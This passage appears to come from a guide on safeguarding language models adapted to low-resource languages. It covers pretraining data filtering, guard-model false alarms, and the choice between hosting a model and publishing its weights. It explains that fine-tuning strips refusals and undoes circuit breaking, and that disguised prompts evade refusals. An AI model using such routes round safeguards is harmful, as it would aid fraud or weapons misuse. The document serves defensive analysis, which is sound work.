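Refusal training changes how a model responds, but it usually leaves the knowledge needed to answer in the weights. An upstream developer can instead remove documents on a dangerous subject before the first stage of training. O'Brien and colleagues did this for biology related to biological weapons, training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They used a word list to flag suspicious documents. One version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the text. In another, a small classifier checked the flagged documents from the last part of training and kept those it judged harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

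Fine-tuning the filtered models on ordinary Wikipedia text, which resembles what a local team does, did not restore the knowledge that filtering had removed. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that disrupts how a finished model processes harmful material. The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology text, more than ten times what defences added after the first stage of training could withstand.

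Fine-tuning can remove a refusal with a few examples because the model already has the knowledge to answer. If that knowledge was filtered out of the training data, fine-tuning has to teach it, which takes far more data and training. Filtering therefore offers some protection even against people who control the weights.

A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information that someone pastes into a prompt or that a search tool finds. None of the defences tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. The tests used questions about related knowledge and didn't measure whether anyone could build a weapon. *Open Technical Problems* also cites a test in which filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, so the result may depend on how the developer filters the data. A local team can't add this protection without training a new model from scratch, but it can ask whether the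 upstream developer filtered the data and tested the result.

Filtering can't prevent scams in the same way. A scammer's friendly message to a supposed wrong number uses greetings, small talk and polite requests, which appear throughout ordinary text. A model trained without that text couldn't hold a conversation, which is an ability local adaptation is meant to improve. A developer can remove documents full of slurs, but *Open Technical Problems* concludes that filtering out toxic text doesn't create the durable protection that filtering out a whole technical field can. A model can still write an insult with ordinary words, and the user can supply the slur.

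### A small public-service chatbot

Suppose a city government wants a Tamil chatbot that explains benefits and helps with forms. The model has three billion parameters, the city runs it on its own server, and nobody outside can download the weights. The city expects 5,000 questions a day.

The main danger is bad advice to ordinary users. Fraudsters gain almost nothing, because commercial chatbots write better Tamil and the city can close their accounts. The city should therefore launch the chatbot if it answers local questions safely. But it should limit the chatbot to public services and send medical questions and people in crisis to trained staff.

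Showing that dangerous answers are rare requires checking many answers. If native speakers read $n$ randomly chosen answers and find none that are dangerous, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about $3/n$. After 300 clean answers, that limit is 1%, or 50 dangerous answers a day if the service gives 5,000. Lowering the limit to five a day would take 3,000 clean answers. The city could start with a few hundred users and keep checking answers as the service grows.

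A guard model would also block some harmless questions. At the false-alarm rates in the Tamil tests, LlamaGuard-3 8B would block about 385 a day and LlamaGuard-4 about 1,475. Questions about benefits might trigger fewer false alarms than the test prompts did, so the city should measure the rate on its own questions. The city could also have the guard send flagged messages to staff instead of blocking them.

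| Measurement | Result that would change the decision | What the city should do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous answers to local questions | Reviewers find several in the first few hundred | Use answers written by staff and let the model only choose among them |
| Harmless questions blocked | More than staff can follow up | Replace the guard or restrict it to a few serious subjects |
| Messages from people in crisis | The system often misses them in Tamil | Delay the launch until it reliably passes them to a person |
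| Questions outside public services | Many people ask about medicines anyway | Add answers that a pharmacist has checked |

The decision would change if the model no longer answered questions about self-harm carefully, even if its overall compliance rate stayed the same, but not if it complied with phishing requests more often.

### Downloadable weights from a much stronger model

Suppose a team has adapted one of the strongest open-weight models to a low-resource language and wants to publish the weights. People could then use the model offline and build on it, but the team couldn't monitor how they used it or withdraw it.

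The team should assume that a determined wrongdoer will remove the refusals, and should compare what the models can do without them. The invented figures below use the earlier measure, willingness times ability. The base and adapted models have a willingness of 1 because they can be downloaded, while the commercial chatbot keeps its refusals.

| Model | Willingness | Ability | Usable answers per 100 requests |
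|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.00 | 0.40 | 40 |
| Adapted model | 1.00 | 0.85 | 85 |
| Commercial chatbot | 0.50 | 0.60 | 30 |

The adapted model gives a wrongdoer 45 more usable answers per 100 requests than the best alternative, and perfect safety training wouldn't change that figure. People can disguise a phishing request, so the chatbot might almost never refuse one. If its ability were also 0.90, it would produce nearly 90 usable answers per 100 requests, and the adapted model would add little except privacy and freedom from account bans. The most important measurement is therefore how well the best alternative writes the language.

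Given the numbers in the table, the team should start by hosting the model and giving the weights only to organisations it has vetted. This would delay some of the benefits, especially for people who need to work offline, so the team should also decide in advance which results would allow it to publish the weights.

| Measurement | Result that favours publishing | Result that favours hosting |
|---|---|---|
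| Ordinary messages, graded by native speakers | A commercial chatbot does about as well | The adapted model is clearly better than every alternative |
| Blind conversations over several days | It is no more convincing than the alternatives | It wins people's trust more often |
| Harmless technical questions | Translated answers from the base model are just as useful | The adapted model helps people do things that translation doesn't |
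| Effort needed to repeat the adaptation | Another team could do it in days with public data | It depends on data that only this team has |
| Local defences | Banks delay suspicious payments and platforms employ moderators | Fraudsters can move money quickly and nobody reads reports |

If another group could easily repeat the adaptation, withholding the weights would achieve little. The team should read the upstream developer's tests for severe misuse and avoid adding abilities or tools that would increase the risk of such misuse.

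The compliance rate matters to people who will use these weights unmodified, though it doesn't determine whether the team should publish them. If the team publishes, it should choose the version that handles harmful requests best without refusing too many harmless ones, and supply a guard model that is on by default.
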